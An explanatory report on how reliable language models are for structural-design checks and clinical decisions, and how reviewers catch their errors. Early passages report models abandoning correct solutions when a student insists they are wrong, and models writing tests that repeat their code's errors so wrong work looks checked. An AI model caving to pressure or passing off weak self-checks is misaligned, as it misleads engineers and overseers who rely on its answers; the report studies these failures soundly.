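The best language models now solve nearly all simple textbook problems. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 200 flat trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars joined at their ends, and accuracy ranged from 64.5% to 97.0%. The forces in these trusses depend only on geometry, supports and loads, so a model can't get them wrong by giving a bar the wrong stiffness. About half of the problems came from published textbooks, so some models may have seen them before.

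The models were less dependable when challenged. Apostolakis and colleagues also showed them correct solutions with a message from a student insisting that the work was wrong. In 1.6% to 50.0% of responses, depending on the model, the model rejected a correct solution to a problem it had solved itself. An engineer who challenges a model's answer therefore can't treat a reversal as evidence that the answer was wrong.

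In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, a much harder task. The models had to write parts of finite element programs for problems such as bending plates, vibrating structures and metal that stays deformed after unloading. The best model got 87.1% of single attempts right.

The researchers tried each of the 17 tasks five times, which let them estimate two other figures. If *c* of the five attempts were right, then for three attempts chosen at random from the five

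- the chance that at least one is right is 1 − C(5 − *c*, 3)/C(5, 3);
- the chance that all three are right is C(*c*, 3)/C(5, 3).

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and it is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. If three of a model's five answers are right and we pick three of the five at random, the chance that at least one is right is 100%, but the chance that all three are right is only 10%. An engineer who can't tell which answers are right needs a model that is consistently right.

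When Claude Opus 5 could run and revise its code, it succeeded at least once in three attempts 96.5% of the time, but succeeded in all three only 77.1% of the time. No model succeeded in all three attempts more than 78.8% of the time with either of the two standard setups.

Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 runs in which a model finished its work but submitted wrong code. In 73.1% of them the model's own tests covered too little, and in 70.3% it relied on generic consistency checks. For the 6 m beam, one such check would be that the supports carry 120 kN. In 28.5% of the runs, the tests contained the same error as the code. An exploratory setup with separate agents for coding and testing raised the rate of three successes to 88.8%.

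These results suggest that the newest models are considerably better at structural calculations than those in the 2025 tests. But the tasks came with detailed specifications, so they didn't test whether a model would choose the right supports from an ordinary request. There seems to be no published test of Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 or any other model newer than GPT-5.4 on the Miami frames, or on the same frames with different supports.

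## What an approval of a structural design has to cover

An engineer needs more than a correct analysis to approve a structure. In the frame tests, the researchers gave the language models the loads and supports. Someone approving a real design also has to judge whether the loads and supports are right, whether the code of practice fits the structure, and whether the drawings match the calculations.

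### Who is responsible

The designing engineer is responsible for the design and states that it meets the requirements. An independent checker, who took no part in the design, looks for mistakes the designer missed. The building authority decides whether the project may legally go ahead. Its staff usually examine the calculations in less depth than the engineers did, and a permit doesn't normally relieve the designer of responsibility.

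The UK's *Design Manual for Roads and Bridges* grades the independent check by the difficulty of the structure, from Category 0 for the simplest to Category 3 for complex or unusual ones. A colleague of the designer can check a simple structure, but a Category 2 check needs a separate team and a Category 3 check needs a separate organisation. In Northern Ireland, the forms that accompany the Department for Infrastructure's *Technical approval of highway structures (BD2/02) DEM 040/02* (2007) show that the designer first seeks approval in principle. Design and check certificates follow, and these differ by category.

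This grading gives unfamiliar structures the most independent check, but only if someone recognises at the start that the structure is unusual.

AI can undermine that independence. For Category 2 and 3 checks, the Institution of Structural Engineers wants the designer to record which language model the design team used, and the checker to avoid any tool built on the same model. Many companies' in-house tools are commercial models under another name, so two firms could unknowingly use the same model and miss the same errors. Using a different model may not be enough. In the replication of the triage study, models from three companies mostly gave the same disputed answer about an asthma case.

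### AI plan checks in Los Angeles

After the Eaton and Palisades fires of January 2025, thousands of households around Los Angeles needed permits to rebuild. That July, LA County launched a pilot of eCheck, an AI tool from the company Archistar that compares building plans with zoning rules (LA County, 2025). The pilot was open to owners of fire-damaged single-family homes in two communities. Owners uploaded their drawings as a PDF, received a report within ten business days, and included it in their permit application.

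The tool's scope has since grown. LA County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026), a set of draft slides for a March 2026 presentation, shows that the tool compares the height and footprint of a like-for-like rebuild with those of the old house, allowing increases of up to 10%. It also checks some building code rules, such as those for minimum room sizes, ceiling heights, window area, smoke alarms and stairways.

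The tool does not check structural safety. The slides list "Structural Plans and Calculations" among its current limitations, along with energy documents and mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. A house could therefore get a clean report even if a roof beam is half as strong as it should be.

The tool doesn't make the final decision either. The slides mention the "need for human review" when a county planner receives a report. The City of Los Angeles has a separate programme, also with Archistar. According to the Los Angeles Mayor's Office, the city's tool is meant to find problems before applicants submit plans to the Department of Building and Safety, and applicants can skip the AI test and use the existing plan check.

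These limits make the tool less risky. If it misreads a ceiling height, a planner may catch the mistake, and the error is unlikely to cause a collapse. But the word "compliance" on a report could mislead a homeowner who doesn't know which rules the tool checked. The slides include a question about how the county is checking the program's accuracy, but no error rate.

### Questions about a fire safety code

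Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, tested twelve language models on Hong Kong's fire safety code. Fire safety is a different subject from structural strength, but it requires similar reading of technical rules. The researchers wrote 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions with GPT-5's help, and practising architects and engineers checked the questions.

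Local professionals then rated the open answers from four of the models, one of which was run in two modes, without knowing which model had written each one. The ratings below are out of 100.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open answers, accuracy | Open answers, clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.0% | 65.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 89.3% | 64.1 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 61.9 | 69.1 |
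| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 57.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.5% | 57.4 | 67.2 |

Flawed answers also earned points, so an accuracy rating of 66 doesn't mean that 66% of the answers were right. An answer got 100 if it was fully accurate, 90 if it had a minor flaw, 80 if it cited a real but irrelevant clause, 60 if it omitted critical information, 30 if it made something up and 0 if it misunderstood the rule. A model that omitted critical information every time would therefore score 60, more than GPT-4.1 got. Most of the answers had a major problem.

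One question describes a restaurant with about 80 customers and a main door that swings inwards, to keep the pavement clear. The code doesn't allow this, because a door serving more than 30 people must open in the direction of escape. To answer correctly, a model has to find the rule and compare the number of customers with the threshold. An answer that gives only a general rule about doors may read well but be useless to the architect.

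Building codes are full of such conditions, as well as exceptions and references to other clauses. Qiu and colleagues don't report how many errors came from each. But we would expect a model that finds the right topic and then fails to apply the whole rule to include an irrelevant clause or miss a condition. Dane and Naser (2025), in *Transforming Structural Engineering*, also write that current models struggle with ambiguous or context-sensitive code language.

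The user's wording also affects accuracy. When the multiple-choice prompt didn't mention Hong Kong, Claude's score fell from 86% to 81%, and the best model, Grok-4, dropped from 90% to 84%. An engineer who forgets to name the place may get an answer that is correct for a different one.

The ratings have their own problems. The researchers excluded 32 of the 100 open questions because the experts disagreed so strongly on them, so the results cover only the questions with clearer answers. Some raters were harsher once they knew the text came from an AI, and there were no human answers to rate for comparison. Automatic scoring wouldn't have solved these problems. Qiu and colleagues tried four measures of how closely an answer resembled the reference answer, and none correlated significantly with the experts' accuracy ratings, though three correlated moderately with clarity.

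### Programs that check a digital building

A language model can also write a program that checks a three-dimensional digital model of a building. An engineer can then read, correct and reuse the program. In *ARCHER*, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried this for ten rules from real codes. They work for a government agency in Singapore, where a project may have to satisfy thousands of rules.

Experts first rewrote each rule as a clear sequence of steps. They also labelled parts of digital buildings, such as staircases, with one of five results: pass, fail, not applicable, "alert" if the digital building lacked necessary information, and "manual check" if a program couldn't settle the question. The last two let the program avoid guessing when information is missing or a staircase has an odd shape.

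The score is the number of parts the program labels correctly, divided by the number labelled by the program, the expert or both. Suppose an expert labels ten staircases. The program finds eight of them, labels seven of those correctly, and also labels two objects that the rule doesn't cover. It scores 7/12, or 58%, although it was right about seven of the eight staircases it found. This is a sensible way to score a safety check because a staircase the program never examines could be dangerous.

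The four language models' programs scored 47% on average when the models had only the rule to work from. The average rose to 85% when separate agents planned, wrote and repeatedly tested each program against examples the experts had labelled. DeepSeek-v4-flash reached 95%. Even with this help, GPT-OSS-120B, which the NHS study also used, scored only about half as high as GPT-5.5.

The scores on the test buildings, which included some unfamiliar variations, are encouraging but probably a little too high. The researchers reported the score of the best version of each program, and their formula implies that they chose that version by its score on the test building. A permit office wouldn't know which version was best. The experts had also resolved the ambiguities in each rule before the models started, which is a large part of the work. Anand and colleagues note that programs can measure even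 the dimensions of a parking lot in several plausible ways.

*Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (2025) compared eight older models by an easier standard. Its success rate is the share of checking scripts that run without errors. As the frame tests showed, a script can run and still be wrong, so this rate doesn't measure how often the verdicts are right.

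### The Citicorp tower

Even a program that applied every clause correctly could approve a dangerous design if the code left out a critical load. Engineers often use the Citicorp tower in New York, completed in 1977, as an example. A church stood on one corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, put the 59-storey tower on four tall legs at the middle of its sides instead of at the corners. V-shaped steel braces carry the wind forces to the legs.

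New York's code required engineers to check only wind blowing straight at one face of a building. This is usually enough because a building that can resist those winds can typically resist diagonal ones too, as Engineers Ireland's *Citicorp Center tower* explains.

In 1978, after a student asked about the legs, LeMessurier calculated the effect of a diagonal wind. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) reports that it increased the force in half of the braces by 40%. Simple geometry gives nearly the same figure. A wind force at 45 degrees is equivalent to two forces at right angles to the faces, each 71% as large. Their effects cancel out in some braces, and in others they add up to 141% of the effect of the same wind force blowing straight at one face.

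The braces could have withstood this, but their joints were a problem. LeMessurier had specified welds, which make a joint as strong as the steel it connects. The steel supplier proposed cheaper bolts, and LeMessurier's New York office agreed. Bolts were a reasonable choice, but the office had sized them only for wind on the building's faces. It had also classified the braces as trusses rather than columns, which exempted the joints from a safety factor.

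The bolts were much more sensitive to wind than the braces. Wind pulls a joint apart, while the building's weight presses it together, so the bolts carry only the difference. Morgenstern reports that a 40% increase in the wind's pull raised the load on the bolts by 160%. For both figures to be right, the weight must have cancelled three-quarters of the original pull.

| | Wind on a face | Diagonal wind |
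|---|---|---|
| Pull from the wind | 100 | 140 |
| Pressure from the weight | 75 | 75 |
| Force on the bolts | 25 | 65 |

LeMessurier estimated a 1 in 16 chance each year of a storm strong enough to tear the weakest joint apart. At that rate, the chance of at least one such storm in ten years is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or 48%. A heavy concrete block near the top of the tower, designed to reduce swaying, would lower the yearly chance to 1 in 55, but it needed electricity, which a storm could cut off.

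LeMessurier told the owners, and welders strengthened the joints at night while people used the offices by day. *Blown Away*, a blog post from NIST, the US standards institute, describes how Hurricane Ella approached on 1 September 1978, before the work was finished, and then turned away. The public learned about the repair only in 1995, from Morgenstern's article. NIST names the student as Diane Hartley, but ENR's *Book Review*, on a later account of the case, says she never spoke to LeMessurier herself.

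### Were diagonal winds really worse?

NIST researchers later questioned the reason for the repair. *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019) analysed a similar tower using wind tunnel measurements from a Japanese university. Sensors at 500 points on a model had recorded the pressure 1,000 times a second, so the researchers could calculate the forces in the structure from moment to moment.

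| Peak value | Wind on a face | Diagonal wind |
|---|---|---|
| Overturning moment (billion N·m) | 6.58 | 4.35 |
| Force in the most heavily loaded leg (million N) | 104 | 74 |
| Capacity used in the most heavily loaded brace studied | 82% | 61% |

Diagonal winds were less severe on every measure. The main limitation was that the model stood alone in open terrain, while the real tower has neighbours that affect the wind. Park and colleagues also had to choose the sizes of the steel members because they didn't have complete plans.

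*Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* (Duthinh, 2020) partly answered the first objection with data from the original wind tunnel tests, which had included the surrounding buildings. LeMessurier had said in a 1995 lecture that those tests showed higher overturning moments for winds on the faces. Duthinh thinks LeMessurier treated a diagonal wind as two full face winds that peak at the same moment, which would double the force in some braces. In reality the peaks don't coincide, but the computers of the 1970s couldn't calculate the forces in each brace over time.

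Duthinh also points out that a 2017 American standard applies only 75% of each wind load when two act together. This supports the case against the diagonal wind less than it seems to, because 75% from each side still gives some braces 1.5 times the force from wind on one face alone. The case therefore depends on the moment-by-moment analysis.

NIST concludes that the strengthening would have been unnecessary if the building had been safely designed for winds on its faces. But Park and colleagues calculated the forces in the main members, not the strength of the actual bolts. If the New York office wrongly left out a safety factor, the joints may have been too weak even for face winds. The reanalysis therefore casts doubt on the diagonal wind as the cause of the danger, but it doesn't show that the original joints were safe.

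The tower would have passed a clause-by-clause wind check whichever account is right. The method NIST gives as typical of 1970 set the wind pressure by height alone, from about 1.0 kilopascal near the ground to 1.7 near the top. It didn't cover the swirls of air that make a tall building vibrate from side to side. Park and colleagues found that, for wind on a face, this sideways effect produced a peak overturning moment 12% higher than the wind's direct push did. Engineers had to go beyond the listed requirements to find out which wind direction was most dangerous, and they still disagreed forty years later.

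### What professional bodies say about AI

The Institution of Structural Engineers strongly discourages using language models to check structural designs without human review. It says the models lack the experience, judgment and understanding of context to recognise "subtle but serious errors". A designer may use one to look for omissions or inconsistencies, but a competent chartered or licensed engineer must then check the work and accept responsibility for it. Anyone who uses a language model to produce a calculation remains responsible for the result.

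This guidance's claim that language models can't reliably perform calculations is dated. It illustrates the claim with a GPT-4 answer from June 2025, and the best newer models do much better. But the rule about responsibility doesn't depend on how well a model calculates, because a model can't hold a licence or answer to a court or a professional body.

American guidance is similar but more general. Dane and Naser cite the American Society of Civil Engineers' code of ethics, which tells engineers to consider the capabilities and limitations of new technologies. They describe AI tools as partners for engineers, not replacements, and suggest that the profession set a minimum level of care by writing standards for AI-driven design. In Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Practical applications of AI in engineering design*, two engineers from the firm IMEG write that the engineer of record, the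 licensed engineer in charge of a project's design, remains responsible for every decision, whether or not AI helped. They say this fits the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics.

None of these rules or permit programmes authorises an AI system to approve a structural design without an engineer. In its part of the March 2026 presentation, Archistar claims that some cities allow "full automated approval" of building plans by eCheck, but it doesn't name the cities or say whether those approvals cover structural safety. The claim therefore doesn't establish that any AI system has this authority. Confirming that none has it anywhere would take a survey of permit authorities.

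## Whether the system or a human reviewer catches the error

Professional bodies want an engineer to check what a language model produces, and most of the medical systems described above leave the final decision to a doctor or pharmacist. This protects people only if the reviewer notices when the output is wrong. A system can help by flagging cases it is likely to get wrong, or by abstaining, which means passing the case to a person or another method instead of answering. To identify these cases, developers can use the system's stated confidence, the consistency of its answers, the case's distance from the training data, or a method called conformal prediction.

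### Stated confidence

The simplest approach is to ask the system for a confidence figure with each answer and send low-confidence answers to a person. This works only if the figure follows the system's accuracy. A system is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, used the expected calibration error to measure how far each model's confidence was from its accuracy. They sorted each model's answers into ten bands by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 at 75% confidence, of which 28 (70%) are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points,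 so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

The researchers asked five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 got 82–84% right, and its stated confidence was slightly lower than that. It was the only reasonably well-calibrated model of the five.

Even a perfectly calibrated system may not help anyone find its wrong answers. For example, a system could state 83% confidence for every answer and be right 83% of the time. In the triage test, ChatGPT Health was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

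Tahermazandarani and colleagues also replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models differed widely in how often they chose it, and some kept picking wrong options with high confidence. The test is a little unfair, because the question still contained all the information and only the correct option was missing. To be marked correct, a model that could identify the right drug had to choose a statement that wasn't strictly true. The "None of the other answers" option that Bedi and colleagues used avoids this problem.

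Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, had a language model delete the details needed to answer medical exam questions, and tested models on each question with and without an option to abstain. Adding the option generally increased the models' uncertainty far more than deleting the details did. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. Developers should therefore offer the option explicitly, but they can't assume that a model will use it when a patient's description is incomplete.

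### Agreement across repeated runs

A developer can also ask the system the same question several times and flag the case if the answers differ. This check is useful for systems like the one in the NHS study, whose reviews of the same patient often varied between runs. It can't reveal an error that the system makes every time.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how common such errors are. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered each question eight times. All eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 questions from the MedQA exam collection, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder, expert-level set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A larger model would probably make fewer such errors, but checking for agreement wouldn't expose the rest.

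The researchers then tried to separate the right unanimous answers from the wrong ones. Their software checks whether the eight explanations support one another. It also searches for evidence against the answer, shows that evidence to the model, and asks the question eight more times. The model changed 14.0–26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of its right ones, depending on the test. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but the model kept most of its wrong answers.

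### Distance from the training data

A distance check uses only the input, whereas stated confidence and agreement depend on the system's answers. The developer describes each training case with a list of numbers, such as a beam's depth, width and concrete strength. Because the numbers have different units, the developer divides each one by its usual spread. The software then measures how far a new case is from the most similar training cases, and flags the case if that distance is greater than, say, 95% of the distances for ordinary cases held out of training.

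Suppose the depths of the training beams have a standard deviation of 150 mm and the deepest is 900 mm. A beam 4,000 mm deep is more than 20 standard deviations from its nearest neighbour in depth alone, so the software would flag it. The method can also detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. A height of 190 cm and a weight of 45 kg are each unremarkable in adults, but few adults have both.

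However, the software can only compare what someone has recorded. The wrongly restrained beam and the drug list without the steroid nasal spray would both look familiar. The measure also gives weight to every number the developer includes, even those that don't affect the answer, so it can flag harmless differences and miss a small one that matters.

Outsiders usually can't see the text a chatbot was trained on, but a developer can instead compare a new question with a collection of tested questions, using numbers that a language model assigns to each text. However, two prescriptions that differ only in whether they say "tablet" or "gel" may get very similar numbers, even though the difference can change the advice.

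### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The developer needs calibration cases that have known answers and weren't in the model's training data. In one version, Machcha and colleagues give each calibration case a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so a low probability produces a high score.

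The developer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If *n* is the number of calibration cases and *α* the share of misses allowed, the threshold is the score in position

*k* = (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up.

For a new case, the set includes every option with a score no higher than the threshold. With 19 calibration cases and an allowed miss rate of 10%, *k* is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.72, the set includes every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.28. Here are two hypothetical patients.

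| Option | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the combination | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Reduce the dose | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Monitor | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| No action | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Resulting set | Avoid | Avoid or reduce |

The system could answer for patient A and pass patient B to a pharmacist.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new case is drawn in the same way as the 19 calibration cases, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when all 20 scores are sorted. It falls in one of the first 18 positions 90% of the time, and the set then includes the right answer. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though the sets are larger.

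The argument requires the new case to resemble the calibration cases. Suppose the calibration patients all had healthy kidneys and the new patients have kidney failure. The model may often give a low probability to the right answer for these patients, so that only 60% of their scores are at or below 0.72. The sets then contain the right answer 60% of the time, but the software still labels them 90% sets. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a review of predictions about materials, gives the same warning for inputs that differ substantially from the calibration data.

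As with overall accuracy, the sets can include the right answer for 90% of all patients but for a much smaller share of unusual ones. The share can also be lower among the cases the system answers if it answers only when the set has one option. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sets have one option and the larger sets all include the right answer. If overall coverage is 90%, 100 of the 500 single answers are wrong, an error rate of 20%.

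### Uncertain predictions for strong steel

*Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (Boruah, 2026) shows how large such a gap can be. The study used data on 437 steel samples to predict fatigue strength, the limit on how much repeated stress steel can take before it cracks. The model's average error was only 18.3 megapascals (MPa), for steels with strengths from 225 to 1,190 MPa.

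For a numerical prediction, the score is the difference between the predicted and measured values. The software forms a range around each prediction by adding and subtracting the threshold. Boruah aimed for ranges that would contain the measured strength 90% of the time and tested them on 50 random splits of the data.

The ranges contained the measured strength 91.8% of the time overall, but only 75.8% of the time for the quarter of steels with the highest predicted strength. If the four groups were about equal in size, the other three averaged about 97%. An engineer who relied on the overall figure would expect the ranges to miss the measured strength about 8% of the time, but they missed it about 24% of the time in the top quarter. Boruah notes that design margins are tightest for these steels.

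Calculating a separate threshold for each quarter mostly solved the problem. All four quarters then had rates of 91.7–93.9%, but the ranges were 12% wider on average. Another method, which estimated how hard each steel was to predict, gave rates of 87.2–94.0% without widening the ranges on average.

Separate thresholds require enough calibration cases in every group. Boruah had about 22. With fewer than nine, the formula for a 90% guarantee gives a position beyond the end of the list, so no finite range meets the guarantee. A developer whose data include no beam close to 4 m deep therefore can't use separate thresholds to fix the guarantee for such beams. Boruah also drew the test steels at random from the same database as the training steels, so even the 75.8% was measured on familiar inputs.

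### The cost of abstaining too often

A system that never answers makes no errors but is useless, so a developer has to report how many cases it leaves unanswered as well as how often its answers are wrong. Wang and colleagues set a 15% limit on the error rate among the unanimous answers their system gave. The system answered 55.3% of the questions with unanimous answers, and 9.0% of the answers it gave were wrong. The table applies these rates to the 746 unanimous answers.

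| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System answers | 376 | 37 | 413 |
| System abstains | 270 | 63 | 333 |

Abstaining stops 63 of the 100 wrong answers. It also sends 270 right answers to a person, so about four out of five referrals are unnecessary. The researchers report that the system could answer about nine in ten of these questions once it had enough calibration data from the same field. Their guarantee, like the one in conformal prediction, doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs.

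Some systems would abstain even more often. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA that searches medical texts until it rates the evidence as sufficient to answer. It reached that point within three searches for only 2,207 of 4,855 dermatology questions (45.5%). If CORA declined all the others, it would leave more than half of the questions unanswered. The paper compares accuracy only on the questions with sufficient evidence, so it doesn't show how many of the others CORA would have got wrong.

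Too many referrals can also make the reviewer careless. Doctors override as many as 95% of alerts from conventional prescribing software, according to earlier research cited in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Reducing the number of referrals doesn't help if the system refers the wrong cases. In the triage test, OpenEvidence declined only mild cases and none of the emergencies it got wrong.

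### Doctors who received wrong advice

If the system gives no warning, the reviewer has to find the error unaided. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, makes this harder. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research in aviation, medicine and the military that attributes the bias to how people divide their limited attention.

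*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which researchers in Pakistan tested whether doctors would catch an AI's errors. The 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

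| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The adjusted difference in reasoning scores was 14 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the share of correct diagnoses in those cases was about 29 points lower. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

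The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but because it had no group without AI, it can't show whether doctors would have done better with no advice. A system that is wrong in half of all cases is also much worse than most hospitals would accept.

Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI system's errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, it was 82.3% and 45.5%.

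*AI Consilium* (2026) describes another randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy. Adding visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

### Pharmacists who found more serious errors

The study by Ong and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. Six pharmacists in Singapore looked for prescribing errors in 40 invented but realistic patient cases from 16 medical and surgical specialties. The cases contained 91 errors, and an expert panel judged that 29 of them could cause serious harm. Each pharmacist reviewed some cases alone and others with a report from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

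Pharmacists found 61% of the errors with the model's report and 46% without it. They found 66% of serious errors with the report, which is 1.5 times the accuracy of pharmacists alone, according to the abstract. That implies about 44% without it. The model alone found 52%.

The study was small, and the overall difference between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The gap in serious errors was about six of the 29. The result is promising, but it could change in a larger trial.

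Pharmacists also did worse with the model on one type of error, finding 52% of the inappropriate doses on their own and 43% with the report. Ong and colleagues note that the model's training didn't focus on carefully checked or up-to-date dosing guidelines. They compare the result with earlier research in which wrong AI predictions made radiologists less accurate. The same report may therefore have helped pharmacists find an interaction and led them to miss a wrong dose.

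### Why both results can hold

AI advice helps when it leads a reviewer to correct a mistake and hurts when it leads them to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The average effect combines both cases, so whether it is positive or negative depends largely on how often the AI is right.

Chanda and colleagues had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, then showed them CORA's answers and sources and let them revise their answers. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 decisions, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

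When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer 35.4% of the time. We can use these two rates to estimate what would happen with a better or worse system. Suppose that doctors alone are right 70% of the time, and that the system's errors are unrelated to theirs. If *a* is the system's accuracy, the change in the doctors' accuracy is

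0.30 × *a* × 0.643 − 0.70 × (1 − *a*) × 0.354.

| Accuracy of the system | Change in the doctors' accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | +15 points |
| 70% | +6 points |
| 50% | −3 points |
| 30% | −12 points |

The break-even point is about 56%. Doctors who behaved the same way throughout would gain from the system on familiar cases but lose on a group of unfamiliar ones where it is usually wrong. If that group is small, results would still clearly improve on average. Real doctors would probably change how much they trust a system as they saw it succeed or fail, so the figures are only a rough guide.

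*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with one of the more favourable results in the table. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, so pathologists had few opportunities to be misled. In 32 observations (0.6%), pathologists were less accurate after using the AI, and 12 of these met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

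### When a citation supports the wrong answer

Doctors who used CORA kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when none of the cited sources seemed to support CORA's wrong answer. They did so in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) when at least one source seemed to support it.

Apparent support had some value, because it was more common when CORA was right. Doctors who were initially wrong accepted CORA's correct answer 76.9% of the time when a source seemed to support it and 34.0% of the time when none did. But there were few wrong answers, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so questions with convincing sources for a wrong answer may have been harder for other reasons.

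The result is still worrying for advice that is right only in some conditions, such as the fixed methadone ratio, because a genuine source can seem to support it.

Doctors may do better if the software shows them which recommendations to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors in which half of the recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

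This result may overstate how well the warning would work on errors ChatGPT makes on its own. The researchers inserted the mistakes into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make them too. With an unfamiliar patient, all four models might make the same mistake, and the light would be green despite it.

### Answering before or after seeing the AI's answer

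A reviewer can read the AI's answer and judge whether it is right, or reach an independent answer first and then compare the two. Reading the AI's answer first is quicker, but may draw the reviewer's attention to the findings that support that answer.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be chance.

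Doctors who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. This doesn't show that this order is safer, because the researchers didn't deliberately introduce errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so following it was usually a good strategy. To find out which order protects patients when the system is wrong, a trial would have to vary the order and include wrong advice.

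Wrong AI advice can still mislead reviewers who give their own answer first. The doctors in the CORA study all answered first, yet they gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, also before seeing the AI's advice. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgments about whether the percentage was above 25%, but also to overturn 38 right ones. Time pressure didn't make them overturn right judgments more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

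The main benefit of having reviewers answer before they see the system's recommendation may be the record it leaves. If a pharmacist writes "continue verapamil, ask why it was prescribed" and the system then recommends stopping the drug, the disagreement is visible and the hospital can require a second opinion. When the pharmacist decides with the recommendation already on screen, as the clinician in the NHS study did, nobody can tell whether an agreement reflects the system's influence.

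The system needs to work independently too. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors in the answer-first group pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view, but its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of sampled cases. In the other group, the AI hadn't seen the doctor's answer, and its list included all three diagnoses that doctors had proposed for the same case only 3% of the time. A hospital that wants two separate opinions should therefore send the system the case without the doctor's answer.

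### What engineers would need to test

None of these trials included engineers, so their error rates may not apply to structural checks. The medical evidence is also limited. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used written cases instead of live consultations. An engineer often has more time than a doctor and can test a result with a short calculation. But a structural report with smooth diagrams and forces that balance may be as persuasive as a medical explanation with citations.

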